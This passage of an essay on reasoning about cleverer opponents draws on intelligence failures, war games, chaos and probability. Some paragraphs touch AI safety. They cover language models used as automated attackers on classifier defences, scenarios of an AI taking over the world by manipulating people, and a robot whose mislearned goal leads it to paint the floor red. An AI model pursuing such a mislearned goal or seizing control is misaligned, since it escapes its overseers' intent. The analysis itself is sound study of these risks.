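Attackers make mistakes too. One group reported reducing a defence's accuracy almost to zero, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) traces this result to a bug. Such tests usually allow an attacker to change each pixel's brightness by up to 8 steps out of 255, but in one example the attack changed it by about 83. Within the proper limit, the defence remained meaningfully robust. Some other defences have also withstood attacks, notably training a classifier on attacked pictures, though this makes it less accurate on ordinary ones.

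Breaking a defence also takes skill. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) counts more than 30 published defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. But the language models it tested as automatic attackers in early 2025 beat at most about a fifth of the real defences they faced. Later models may well do better. Designers can't safely assume that an attacker will be weak, but these figures don't show that every attacker is an expert.

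### Mirror-imaging

The German naval reviewers seem to have judged what the Allies would build partly by what they themselves thought worth building. This is mirror-imaging, or judging a foreign opponent by one's own thinking. Richards Heuer, a longtime CIA officer, warned against it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), explaining that analysts use it to fill gaps in what they know about the other side.

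One of Heuer's examples is from 1977, when American analysts saw evidence of what looked like a nuclear weapons test site in South Africa. Many dismissed it because South Africa had no enemy against whom it could usefully drop a bomb. He noted that those who knew least about South Africa were especially likely to argue this way. The South African government later admitted that it had built six bombs.

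These analysts worked out what they would want in South Africa's position and assumed that its leaders wanted the same. They did not underrate anyone's intelligence, so mirror-imaging differs from the error in level-k reasoning, in which a player expects others to think fewer steps ahead than he does. Two opponents can think equally far ahead and still misjudge each other if they want different things.

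Mirror-imaging can also make an observer overlook some of an enemy's options. A commander who would never risk his best ships on a long voyage may not consider that the enemy might. Mirror-imaging is hard to avoid altogether, because an analyst who knows nothing about an opponent has to start with some assumptions, and people do have a good deal in common. The danger is that the analyst forgets these assumptions are guesses.

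### Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941 Japanese aircraft from six carriers attacked the American Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. They killed about 2,400 people and sank or damaged all eight battleships in port.

Torpedoes did much of the damage at Pearl Harbor. A torpedo dropped from an aircraft plunges well below the surface before it levels off, and the water there was only about 40 feet deep. In February 1941 Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, had told the fleet's commander, Admiral Husband Kimmel, that aircraft needed at least 75 feet of water to drop torpedoes, and preferably 150. Kimmel decided against torpedo nets, which would have got in the way of ships in the crowded harbour.

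The Japanese navy was working on the same problem. It fitted its torpedoes with wooden fins that kept them from diving too deep, and its pilots practised dropping them from very low over shallow water. The US Navy clearly underrated its opponent's ingenuity by assuming that all torpedoes had the same limit as the ones it knew.

But the Navy Department had corrected the figure before the attack. In June 1941 it told commanders that torpedoes had recently worked in much less than 75 feet of water and that they should not assume any anchored ship was safe, though it added that attacks in deeper water were more likely. Kimmel evidently gave the correction less weight than the original figure, since he told a later naval inquiry that he had not expected torpedoes to run in the harbour. The 1946 report of Congress's joint committee of inquiry includes both letters.

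American officials had foreseen an air raid on Pearl Harbor, though nobody on the American side had foreseen the wooden fins on the Japanese torpedoes. In January 1941 the Secretary of the Navy, Frank Knox, wrote that a war with Japan might easily begin with a surprise attack on the fleet there, and he put bombs and aerial torpedoes at the top of his list of dangers. Two months later, the commanders of the army and navy air forces in Hawaii described how carriers might launch such a raid at dawn.

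The Americans also misread Japan's aims. They correctly expected it to move into Southeast Asia, but many doubted that it would attack the United States directly, because it could hardly win a long war against a much larger economy. Several Japanese leaders also doubted that Japan could win such a war, but they chose to fight because the American oil embargo would otherwise force them to give up their conquests in China, which they thought was worse.

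Part of the surprise came from missing information. In early December the fleet's intelligence officer told Kimmel that he did not know where Japan's main carriers were. Better information about their position would have helped Kimmel whether or not he underestimated what they could do.

People also disregarded warnings. On the morning of the attack, two soldiers operating a radar set in Hawaii saw a large group of aircraft approaching. The officer they telephoned told them not to worry about it. He thought the aircraft were American bombers from the mainland, a group of which was due that morning from roughly the same direction.

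### 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed movement that governed Gaza, broke through the fence around the territory, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. Israeli intelligence had obtained a version of the plan more than a year earlier. In November 2023 The New York Times described the document, which Israeli officials called "Jericho Wall". The plan, which the attackers followed closely, proposed a barrage of rockets, drones to knock out the cameras and remote-controlled guns along the border, and gunmen crossing on paragliders, on motorcycles and on foot.

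Israeli officials had judged Hamas's attack plan to be beyond the group's ability. In July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned that Hamas had just held a day-long exercise that matched the plan. A colonel in the division responsible for Gaza dismissed her scenario as fanciful.

In February 2025 the Israeli military published an inquiry that found military intelligence had considered Hamas's plan for the attack of October 7, 2023 unrealistic. At worst, officers had prepared for Hamas to cross the border at up to eight points. Hamas had prepared about 60 routes, and more than 5,000 people entered Israel that day. An inquiry by Shin Bet, the domestic security service, found that the agency had received versions of the plan in 2018 and 2022 but had not turned either into a scenario to prepare for.

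Israeli analysts did not have to imagine this attack, because Hamas had already set it out in a plan they had seen, so their mistake differed from the one about torpedoes. Officials recognised the option but thought Hamas lacked the numbers, training and organisation to use it. They partly misjudged its resources and partly failed to appreciate the plan's design, which dealt with the obvious objection. An expensive fence with sensors and automatic guns seemed impassable to a small force, but cheap drones could blind it.

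The military inquiry also found that commanders had misread Hamas's aims. They believed that earlier fighting had deterred it and that it wanted calm, which would bring money and work permits into Gaza. This belief probably made them less likely to question their judgement of Hamas's ability, because officers who think an enemy doesn't want a war have little reason to ask whether it could start one.

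The last warnings came the night before the attack and included dozens of mobile phones in Gaza switching to Israeli SIM cards, which gunmen might need once they crossed the border. Senior officers discussed the signs during the night and decided that an attack was not imminent. Similar activity had occurred before without an attack, so the officers, like the radar operators in Hawaii, had an innocent explanation available.

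### Noise and hindsight

Wohlstetter called the useful clues before Pearl Harbor "signals" and the much larger amount of irrelevant information around them "noise". In September 1941, for example, Tokyo told its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships were in each. American codebreakers read this message two months before the attack, and it now looks like a request for a bombing map. But Tokyo also asked for reports on ships in Manila, Panama and Seattle.

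A calculation shows why one good clue may not be enough. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that Japan will attack Hawaii. He then reads a report that is ten times as likely to appear if such an attack is coming as if it isn't. The probability rises to

(0.01 × 10) / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99),

or about 9%. He would be right to think an attack on Hawaii still unlikely. A second, independent report of the same strength would raise the probability to about 50%, but only if it reached the same analyst. With one report in each of two offices, neither analyst would get past 9%. In 1941 the clues were scattered in much this way.

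Wohlstetter's argument works less well for 7 October, because a detailed enemy plan followed by a matching exercise is much stronger evidence than a request for ship positions. Noise still played a part, since armed groups write many ambitious plans that they never carry out. Analysts who believed every alarming document would overestimate threats, as analysts did with the missile gap and Iraq's weapons.

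Knowing what happened makes it hard to judge any of these cases fairly. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague, Ruth Beyth, asked students how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. They later asked the same students to recall their answers. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had taken place. Heuer thought the same bias led people who investigate intelligence failures to overestimate how easily an analyst could have picked out the reports that mattered, because the investigators already know which ones those were.

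Large organisations write down so many possibilities that an investigator can nearly always find someone who predicted the disaster. He may then wrongly conclude that the leaders ignored a warning rather than lacked imagination, because the person who predicted the disaster often wasn't the one who made the decision, and the decision-maker may never have thought of it.

Written judgements from before the event are the best evidence, because hindsight can't change them. Examples include Stark's figure of 75 feet and the German naval report of July 1944, which described a machine for solving Enigma as possible but not worth Germany building. But hindsight still affects which documents investigators quote, because they look for those that proved important.

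## Crediting an opponent with too much

An observer who learns that he has missed some of an enemy's options may overcorrect and assume that the enemy is using all the ones he missed. This mistake can last longer than underrating an enemy, because a commander who underrates his enemy finds out when the attack comes, while one who overrates him may wait years for an attack that never comes and can always suppose that his precautions prevented it. American intelligence agencies greatly overestimated Soviet missiles in the late 1950s and Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war.

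### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, and called the difference the missile gap.

In the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (December 1957), the intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have its first 10 usable missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought it could have 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first 10. They knew of only four launches from the long-range test site at Tyuratam, two of which had put satellites into orbit. The Joint Staff's intelligence officer thought the other two had also been mainly satellite tests, and that flight tests of a specific ICBM had not begun. But the agencies had good reason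 to respect Soviet engineers, who had fired at least 300 shorter-range missiles since 1953 with very few apparent failures in flight.

The figures described what Soviet industry could probably do. They became a prediction because the agencies also believed Soviet leaders wanted a large force as fast as possible.

The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) traces how the figures fell. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gives the 1961 correction, and its *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) gives the later count. From late 1959 the estimates mainly counted launchers instead of missiles, as the CIA's *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975) explains, so the first row of the table uses a different unit from the rest.

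| Date of estimate | Period it covers | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1960 to mid-1962 | 500 missiles |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 launchers |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| October 1963 | All first-generation sites | 4 launchers |

Day's *Of myths and missiles* also gives the true number as four. If that is right, the forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high, excluding the test range.

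Some analysts had noticed that the missiles were missing. According to a Defense Department history, a working group concluded in April 1960 that Tyuratam was the only operational ICBM site, while the official estimate projected 35 missiles on launchers by that summer. Another estimate, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, reported that an exhaustive review had found no launch site except the test range. It still judged that Soviet factories were producing the missile in series, because the tests had mostly succeeded and had become more frequent. According to the CIA review, the estimators followed the rule that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there was no deployment.

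The rule was reasonable while Americans could see very little of the Soviet Union. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird blame the error partly on Soviet secrecy and false claims by the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and partly on biased analysis in Washington. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the writing of the estimates, admitted in a briefing he drafted in February 1961 that the evidence on numbers was poor. He would have preferred to give no figures, but thought the threat too serious to leave them out.

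Photographs from the Corona spy satellites, which first succeeded in August 1960, helped settle the question. Analysts concluded that the first Soviet ICBM was powerful and reliable but too cumbersome to deploy widely. Around 1958, Soviet leaders had apparently decided to build only a few and concentrate on a smaller successor.

The agencies overestimated how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would build and how smoothly it would build them, rather than imagining some brilliant trick. They did so partly because they knew how vulnerable American bases would be to a large force in 1961. They also underestimated Soviet interest in medium-range missiles aimed at Europe, and in 1963 they still said they had difficulty understanding why the Soviet Union had built so many. British analysts, working from much the same raw intelligence, came closer on the ICBMs but did poorly on the medium-range missiles,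 so each country's assumptions seem to have mattered as much as its evidence.

### Iraq's weapons before 2003

In October 2002 an American national intelligence estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion of March 2003, investigators found some old munitions but no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. In March 2005 a presidential commission led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb reported that American intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

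Analysts had reasons for their suspicions. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered that its nuclear programme was much further advanced than American intelligence had thought. Iraq had also repeatedly deceived inspectors. When analysts later found little sign of current weapons, they put this down to Iraq's skill at hiding them. The commission found that analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof, requiring evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons, and that they tended to discount it when it appeared.

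The judgement on chemical weapons relied heavily on satellite pictures of tanker trucks at suspected sites. Analysts associated these trucks with moving chemical weapons, though the trucks also had ordinary uses. The pictures also seemed to show increasing activity at the sites, but at least part of the increase came from satellites photographing the sites more often.

The commission did not blame analysts for suspecting that Iraq still had weapons. Only a few people close to Saddam Hussein knew about some of his decisions to destroy his stocks and stop nuclear work, and he had a motive to leave the matter unclear because he wanted to deter Iran. The analysts' main fault was treating a reasonable suspicion as nearly certain when they had little recent evidence.

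### When no observation can count against the assumption

Assuming that an opponent is very clever can make a belief about them immune to evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that a country has a hidden arsenal, and inspectors search ten sites and find nothing. If each search had an independent 20% chance of finding an existing arsenal, the probability falls to about 14%. But if the analyst assumes that the country can hide anything, finding nothing is equally likely whether or not the arsenal exists, so his estimate stays at 60% even after a thousand failed searches.

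Analysts can drift into believing that a country can hide anything, though few would claim it outright. Suppose the analyst divides his 60% equally between an arsenal with ordinary concealment and one with perfect concealment. After the ten empty searches, the chance of any arsenal has fallen only to about 45%, and perfect concealment now accounts for 90% of that chance, up from half. He now believes that the country's arsenal, if it exists, is almost certainly perfectly hidden, although he has never seen the country hide anything.

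Counting an empty search as evidence *for* concealment is also a mistake, unless the observer would expect to find more if nobody were hiding anything. An auditor might reasonably distrust accounts with no mistakes, because honest bookkeepers make a few. An inspector who finds an empty warehouse has no such reason for suspicion, because a country without weapons would have plenty of empty warehouses too. Gould and Lewontin make a similar complaint about biologists who propose a new use for a trait whenever the last one fails.

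To make a claim about a clever opponent testable, an observer has to specify what the opponent cannot hide and what should be visible by a certain date if the claim is true. An ICBM force, for example, needed launch sites, supporting equipment and trained crews, which are hard to conceal everywhere at once. The observer should also predict that the opponent will succeed at something a weaker one would fail at, as one could predict from Deep Blue's strength that it would win.

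The American analysts met most of this standard in September 1961. They had learned that launch sites in the field closely resembled those at the test range, so they knew what to look for. They judged that they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBM sites were most likely, and they had found no sites in many of the places they had suspected. They estimated 10 to 25 launchers, with the upper figure allowing for a few sites they might have missed. Further photographs could reduce that allowance, because it depended on how much ground they had not yet seen.

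They also predicted that the Soviet Union would have to start a major building programme within a year if it meant to add 100 or more launchers a year from about 1963, and that they would detect the programme. They forecast 75 to 125 operational launchers for mid-1963. The October 1963 estimate put the number at 105 to 120. The Air Force had dissented in 1961, expecting about 250.

### Players who expected a schemer

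A computer simulation shows how a player can lose by reading too much strategy into a simple opponent. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, programmed players for a bargaining game of 12 rounds. In each round, a sender offers the receiver a share of a sum of money. If the receiver accepts, both keep their shares, and if he refuses, neither gets anything. The players differed in what they assumed about each other:

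| Player | Assumption about the other player |
|---|---|
| Random sender | None: it makes offers at random |
| Reactive sender | None: it offers more after a refusal and less after an acceptance |
| Scheming sender | The receiver is trying to work out whether the sender is random or reactive |
| Simple receiver | The sender is random or reactive |
| Suspicious receiver | The sender is a schemer or random |

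The simple receiver does well against the reactive sender by refusing low offers until they improve. The scheming sender exploits this receiver by opening with a more generous offer than a reactive sender would make. The receiver decides that the offers are random, sees no point in refusing them, and accepts very little for the rest of the game. The suspicious receiver expects this trick. It refuses low offers, pretending that its minimum is higher than it is, and so gets better offers from some schemers.

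The same suspicion did harm when the sender was not scheming. Because a schemer might have made the same offers, the suspicious receiver took five rounds on average to recognise a random sender, compared with two for the simple receiver. It lost more money against the reactive sender. A reactive sender starts by offering nothing, which a schemer would not do, so the suspicious receiver classified the offers as random and accepted most of the low ones. Refusing a few would have revealed the mistake, but it had no reason to refuse them if they were random.

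Alon and colleagues suggest that paranoia may develop in a similar way. People with persecutory delusions tend to blame bad events on other people's malice. In one of their examples, you wave to a friend in the street and he doesn't wave back. He probably didn't see you, but if you read too much into it, you might think he ignored you deliberately, or even followed you there to upset you. On this account, paranoid people can think about other minds perfectly well, but they overthink the intentions of people who aren't plotting anything.

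The simulation makes this idea more precise but doesn't test it, because it includes no human participants. The suspicious receiver lost most when it mistook a responsive partner for a random one, which doesn't look much like paranoia. When the researchers made the players' choices noisier, the receiver took random offers for a schemer's harmless errors, so unpredictable behaviour was not enough to make it suspect deception.

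The programming also made the error hard to avoid, because the suspicious receiver could not consider that its partner might be reactive. The researchers say a player who expected a mix of deep and shallow opponents, as in Camerer and colleagues' model, might do better. People may be more like this player, since most participants in the rock-paper-scissors experiment adapted successfully to their opponents. Alon and colleagues propose testing people against programmed senders. They predict that very paranoid people will do as well as anyone against schemers but will read too much into simple senders.

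### One case in a hundred

How much an odd event should worry someone depends on how common clever adversaries are in such cases. Suppose 1% of small firms employ a skilled embezzler, and an odd entry is ten times as likely to appear in their accounts as in those of honest firms. The odds are the same as for the single report about Hawaii in 1941, so an auditor who finds the entry should put the chance of an embezzler at only about 9%.

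Someone playing chess against Deep Blue doesn't need this calculation, because he knows he is facing a strong player. He only has to judge whether the odd move is good, and its oddness is a poor reason to think it's bad. An auditor who reasons like the chess player assumes he has an opponent without checking.

The number of oddities he looks for also matters. If he checks for 20 unrelated kinds of odd entry, and each appears in 5% of honest firms, he will find at least one in about 64% of honest firms. Even if every embezzler left one, finding one would raise the chance of embezzlement only from 1% to about 1.6%. The satellites over Iraq created a similar problem by taking more pictures of places analysts already suspected.

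A 9% chance may still be worth acting on. If a closer check costs £100 and would save £10,000 when there is an embezzler, the auditor should make it, because it saves £900 on average. But dismissing the bookkeeper at this stage would be unfair in ten cases out of eleven. The best argument for assuming the worst about an opponent is that overestimating one often does less harm than underestimating one. This applies to small precautions, but overestimates also lead to drastic ones. According to Bird and Bird, alarm at the Soviet launches in 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. The belief in Iraq's weapons helped to start a war.

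### Friction, mistakes and narrow skill

Critics also object to arguments that credit an opponent with unlimited cleverness, even when that opponent certainly exists. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus makes this objection to scenarios in which an AI takes over the world by manipulating people. He uses the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea of friction, the many things that get in the way of a plan, such as wrong information, machines that break down, and other people's own aims. Vladimir Putin planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine with only a small circle of advisers, and Elkus argues that everyone from informers to senior officers told him what he wanted to hear. People also outwit systems meant to control them, as when Uber and Lyft drivers, in Elkus's example, worked together to make the companies' software raise prices.

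This problem is easy to miss in chess, because a piece always goes where the player puts it. Outside games, even small risks add up. If a plan has ten steps and each independently has a 90% chance of working, the whole plan works only about 35% of the time.

But a capable planner knows this too, and can choose a plan with fewer steps or prepare a fallback for each one. If each fallback also works 90% of the time, independently of the first attempt, the ten-step plan succeeds about 90% of the time. Fallbacks are not always independent. Putin, for example, would have gained little from more informers if they had all flattered him. Defenders also face friction, such as lost warnings and failed equipment. Elkus concedes that his objections do not decisively refute the scenarios. The objections are a good reason to doubt any particular elaborate plan, but a weaker reason to think that a capable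 opponent will find no plan that works.

Capable opponents also make mistakes. The Soviet Union interrupted its ICBM deployment in 1962, apparently for technical reasons, after it moved on to better missiles. An observer who suspects a trap behind every apparent blunder will miss chances to exploit real ones. If many opponents are each deciding when to attack, the first to attack will often be one who overestimated his chances, so his failure may warn everyone else. This is less reassuring when there are only a few opponents, or when the first attack does serious damage. A defender who relies on an opponent's mistakes also needs those mistakes to happen before an attack succeeds.

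The third criticism is that skill in one field may not carry over to another. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, firmly believed in spirits and séances. A brilliant chess player may be a poor general. The usual reply is that an attacker can choose a field that suits him and recruit people with the skills he lacks. This is fair, but an observer should then look for evidence that the attacker is skilled in that field or able to recruit. Soviet engineers' success with shorter-range missiles was good evidence that they could build an ICBM, which they did, but it did little to show how many their government would choose to deploy.

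## How to reason about an optimiser more capable than oneself

When an opponent searches better than the observer, trying harder to guess its next move does little to help. Other methods rely less on the observer's imagination, but each requires some knowledge the observer may not have.

### Forecast the result from aims and record

A weak chess player who expects Deep Blue to win is relying on its aim and its record, not on its moves. The same method works for a company or an army if the observer knows what it wants. Suppose he is 90% sure that a rival company wants a certain contract. He thinks it will win the contract 95% of the time if it tries, and 5% of the time if it is really after something else. The chance that it wins is

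0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86.

If he learned that the company never fails at anything it tries, his forecast would rise only to about 90%. To forecast more accurately, he would have to learn more about its aims.

In an essay on predicting AI systems, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the hard part is working out a system's aims. In their example, engineers train a robot to find a red square in a labyrinth. The robot may have learned to look for the square or to prefer red ground, and inside the labyrinth both aims produce the same behaviour. Outside, with access to red paint, a robot that prefers red ground would start painting the floor. The engineers could not have predicted this from its perfect record in the labyrinth, because a record is mainly useful for forecasting behaviour in similar circumstances.

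Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also suspect that nobody can reliably predict a highly intelligent system. They assume that no such system can be certain what it will conclude before it has deliberated. Any workable method of predicting the system would have to be simpler than the system itself, so the system could run the method on itself and learn its conclusion early, which contradicts the assumption. They don't prove the assumption and rely on its being intuitive. Even if it is true, it rules out only certainty, and someone who hasn't yet decided what to have for dinner can still be nearly sure of some things they won't eat.

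### Give the unlisted options a number

People who judge by feel give too little weight to the catch-all, the possibility that the answer is not on their list. An observer can instead check how often similar lists turned out to be incomplete. Suppose a security consultant has kept her lists of likely entry points for earlier clients. Those clients later suffered 40 break-ins, and in six of them (15%) the burglar used an entry point not on her list. Because 40 is a small number, she adds one imaginary case of each kind, a standard correction, and gets 7/42, or about 17%.

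For a new building she had given the doors 50%, the windows 30% and the roof 20%. She now lowers these to 42%, 25% and 17%, and leaves 17% for something she has not thought of. The correction matters most when the record is short. If she had seen only ten break-ins, all through listed entry points, the correction would give 1/12, or about 8%, to something unlisted, instead of zero.

Her figure is reliable only to the extent that the new case resembles the old ones. If most of the 40 burglars tried the obvious door, it will be too low for a thief who studies the building for a month. Someone designing defences for classifiers would be far too confident if they allowed only 17% for unforeseen attacks, given how many published defences attackers have beaten. The consultant also can't use the figure to find the missing entrance, but it can still justify an alarm inside the building, which works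 however the burglar got in.

### Look for limits that no strategy can pass

Some limits apply to every opponent. Nobody can draw more energy from a battery than it holds, so an observer who knows a drone's battery capacity can estimate its maximum range without guessing its route.

Mathematicians have proved limits of a different kind, which Wolpert calls "inviolable". In 1990, Cris Moore, then a graduate student at Cornell University, designed a machine on paper that resembles a pinball machine with a single moving part (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Its future is undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can correctly answer every question about where the ball will go.

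Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no single program can decide, for every possible program, whether it is safe to run. Such a proof may be too general to settle a practical question. By the same reasoning, no program can decide for every possible program whether it behaves like a calculator, but engineers still build reliable calculators because they only have to check the ones they make.

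### Heninger's pinball argument

Chaos is a third source of limits. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until they change the outcome completely. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) uses a simplified game to argue that this limits the skill of any intelligence. Three round disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board. Each has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two is 5 cm. The player launches a ball and tries to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

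Imagine two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart. Because a disk is curved, they strike its surface at slightly different angles. If they hit it at an angle θ away from head-on, the difference is *d* / (*R* cos θ). Bouncing doubles this difference, and the balls then travel at least *L* before they reach another disk. By then the distance between them is at least

2*L* × *d* / (*R* cos θ) ≥ (2*L* / *R*) × *d* = 5*d*.

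Every bounce therefore multiplies any error by five or more. Heninger starts with an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from usefully aiming a ball more precisely. After 12 bounces the error is 5¹² times as large, or 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so even the cleverest player can't predict whether a ball aimed at the centre of the next disk will hit it.

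Better equipment helps surprisingly little. A player who can aim to within a tenth of a millimetre can no longer predict the ball's path by the fourth bounce. Aiming a million times more precisely, at the scale of an atom, lets him predict only about eight more bounces.

Critics mostly accept Heninger's calculation but reject his conclusion. In the discussion under a repost of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, several readers object that controlling a ball is a different task from predicting it. Heninger notes that professional players avoid the chaotic part of the board by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it up ramps that return it to them. He takes this as evidence of the ceiling. His critics reply that a player who can keep scoring this way faces no significant ceiling.

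Feedback can also control the chaotic part. Suppose a device measures the ball's position to within 1 mm after each bounce and nudges it back on course. The error grows to about 5 mm by the next disk, still well inside the 2 cm radius, and the device corrects it again. The ball can bounce between the disks indefinitely, although nobody could have predicted its path from the launch. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, a chaotic system that rapid vibration can hold upright. It also objects that arguments from chaos would show that human beings can't plan either.

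Heninger's result limits an opponent who has to act once and then wait. A general who must send sealed orders is closer to that position than one who can radio new orders. To apply the limit, an observer needs to know how often the opponent can measure the situation and correct its actions.

### When a proof holds but its assumptions fail

The pinball proof also assumes that nobody interferes with the machine. Gwern's *Hacking Pinball High Scores* lists ways to convince somebody that you got a high score, beginning with paying a professional to play for you. Commenters on Heninger's argument add moving the ball with a magnet, opening the back of the machine to change its settings, and faking a photograph of the score. The mathematics is still correct in these cases, but it doesn't limit the score the observer sees, which is what the observer cared about.

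An estimate of the drone's range can be wrong for the same reason. Energy conservation still holds if the drone rides on rising air or lands on a roof to recharge, but the battery is no longer its only source of energy. Before trusting a limit, an observer should list its assumptions about the real system and ask which ones an opponent could change. Gwern's collection of sayings on this subject also includes a programmer's warning about some code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it."

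### Reduce the options open to the opponent

An observer who can't predict what an opponent will choose may still be able to reduce its options. Suppose a warehouse has 12 entrances, and each has an independent 5% chance of a weakness that a burglar could find. The chance of at least one weakness is about 46%. Bricking up nine entrances lowers that chance to 14%, and the owner doesn't need to know what any of the weaknesses were.

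One of Heninger's defenders argues that even an unlimited intelligence would lose at Go to an average player who started with enough extra stones, if it could only make legal moves. This is surely right, and it shows how effective a restriction can be when it holds. Someone replies in the same discussion that people are giving AI systems as many advantages as they can.

Restrictions work best when they forbid everything that isn't explicitly allowed. A doorman who admits only listed employees stops even thieves nobody has heard of, which a doorman with a list of known thieves can't do. But the list of employees doesn't help if a thief bribes one of them or comes through the roof. Similarly, Layzell's rule against mains interference didn't exclude radio waves. Restrictions also inconvenience the owner, who has to use the remaining doors too.

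### Invite outside attack

A designer who follows Kerckhoffs's principle can publish a system and let many outsiders attack it. A successful attack reveals a flaw, but if every attack fails, the designer has to judge how strongly that suggests the system is secure.

Surgeons face the same question about a complication that they have never yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simple rule: if something has not happened in *n* cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is about 3/*n*. For 300 failed attacks the limit is 1%. If each attack had a 1% chance of success, and they were independent, the chance that all 300 failed would be

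0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or just under 5%. Higher success rates would make 300 failures even less likely. To get the limit down to 0.1%, the designer would need about 3,000 failures.

This applies only to attackers like those who tried. If the 300 were students and the real threat is a government agency, the result is almost no evidence about what the agency could do. Drawing attackers at random doesn't fully solve the problem. If one attacker in 500 is a specialist who would certainly succeed, 300 random attackers will include no specialist about 55% of the time. The tries must also be independent, so one team trying the same idea 300 times counts as closer to one try than 300.

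Even a success rate of 1% may be too high. An attacker who can try 100 times without penalty has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. According to a comment on *Security Mindset*, a discussion of Gwern's list, people should therefore consider the consequences of failure when estimating how often attackers will succeed. If each failure carries a 20% chance of arrest, an attacker who keeps trying until he succeeds or is caught will succeed only about 5% of the time. Penalising failed attempts can therefore help protect a system, as can making it harder to break.

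Designers can also overestimate the risk from such results. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several of these upper limits compounds their pessimism. Suppose ten locks have each survived 300 attempts, so the 95% upper limit on the success rate against each lock is about 1%. Adding the ten limits gives a total of 10%. But if the ten success rates added up to 10%, the chance of seeing no success in all 3,000 attempts would be about one in ten trillion. The correct 95% limit on the total is about 1%, the same as for a single lock.

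### Millennium Challenge 2002

Armies set up red teams, which play the enemy and try to win. In the summer of 2002 the US military held Millennium Challenge, a $250 million war game involving more than 13,500 people. According to Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015), it was meant to test new ideas about fighting quickly with superior information. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the forces of Red, a country resembling Iraq or Iran, against the American side, Blue. General Buck Kernan, whose command ran the game, promised that Red could win.

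Blue sent Red an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that Blue would attack no matter what he did, so he struck first. He launched missiles from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. The attack overwhelmed Blue's defences and sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes.

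Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, described how Blue had misread him. Blue's ability to intercept phone calls and radio was well known, so Red sent sensitive orders by courier and signalled to aircraft with lights. Blue's planners expected Red to switch to mobile and satellite phones, which they could intercept, once they had destroyed its main communications. Blue's own database contained information about Red's actual methods. An intelligence summary had also linked Red's training flights to a combined missile strike, but Blue did not react when Red rehearsed the attack the day before with about two thirds of the aircraft.

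The controllers then ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship. They had some reason to doubt the original result, because a fault in the simulation had kept Blue from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft. But when a retired naval officer counted the losses again without any hits from those missiles, the total fell by only one ship. Van Riper reports that the controllers had based their figure on the fewest ships Blue needed to continue.

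From 29 July the controllers increasingly decided the results themselves. They ordered Red to expose its air defences to attack and forbade it to fire on arriving troop aircraft or use chemical weapons. When Blue could not gather enough strength to take four islands, the controllers had Red's troops on two of them surrender. Blue failed to find the enemy commander, so the controllers gave it his location every day until his scheduled death on 9 August. Van Riper had already stepped down as head of the Red team, six days into the game. When he complained, Kernan told him that the real enemy "would never have done what you did."

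Kernan was in effect treating his own idea of the enemy as a limit on what the enemy could do. He did have a practical reason to restart the game, because real troops were waiting to practise a landing and were available for only 36 hours. In Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, Zenko defends refloating the ships on these grounds. That justifies continuing the exercise, but not counting what happened afterwards as a test. Officials nevertheless announced that the game had validated all 11 of its major concepts. The U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls it a "major milestone", although elsewhere it states that the controllers had scripted the ending.

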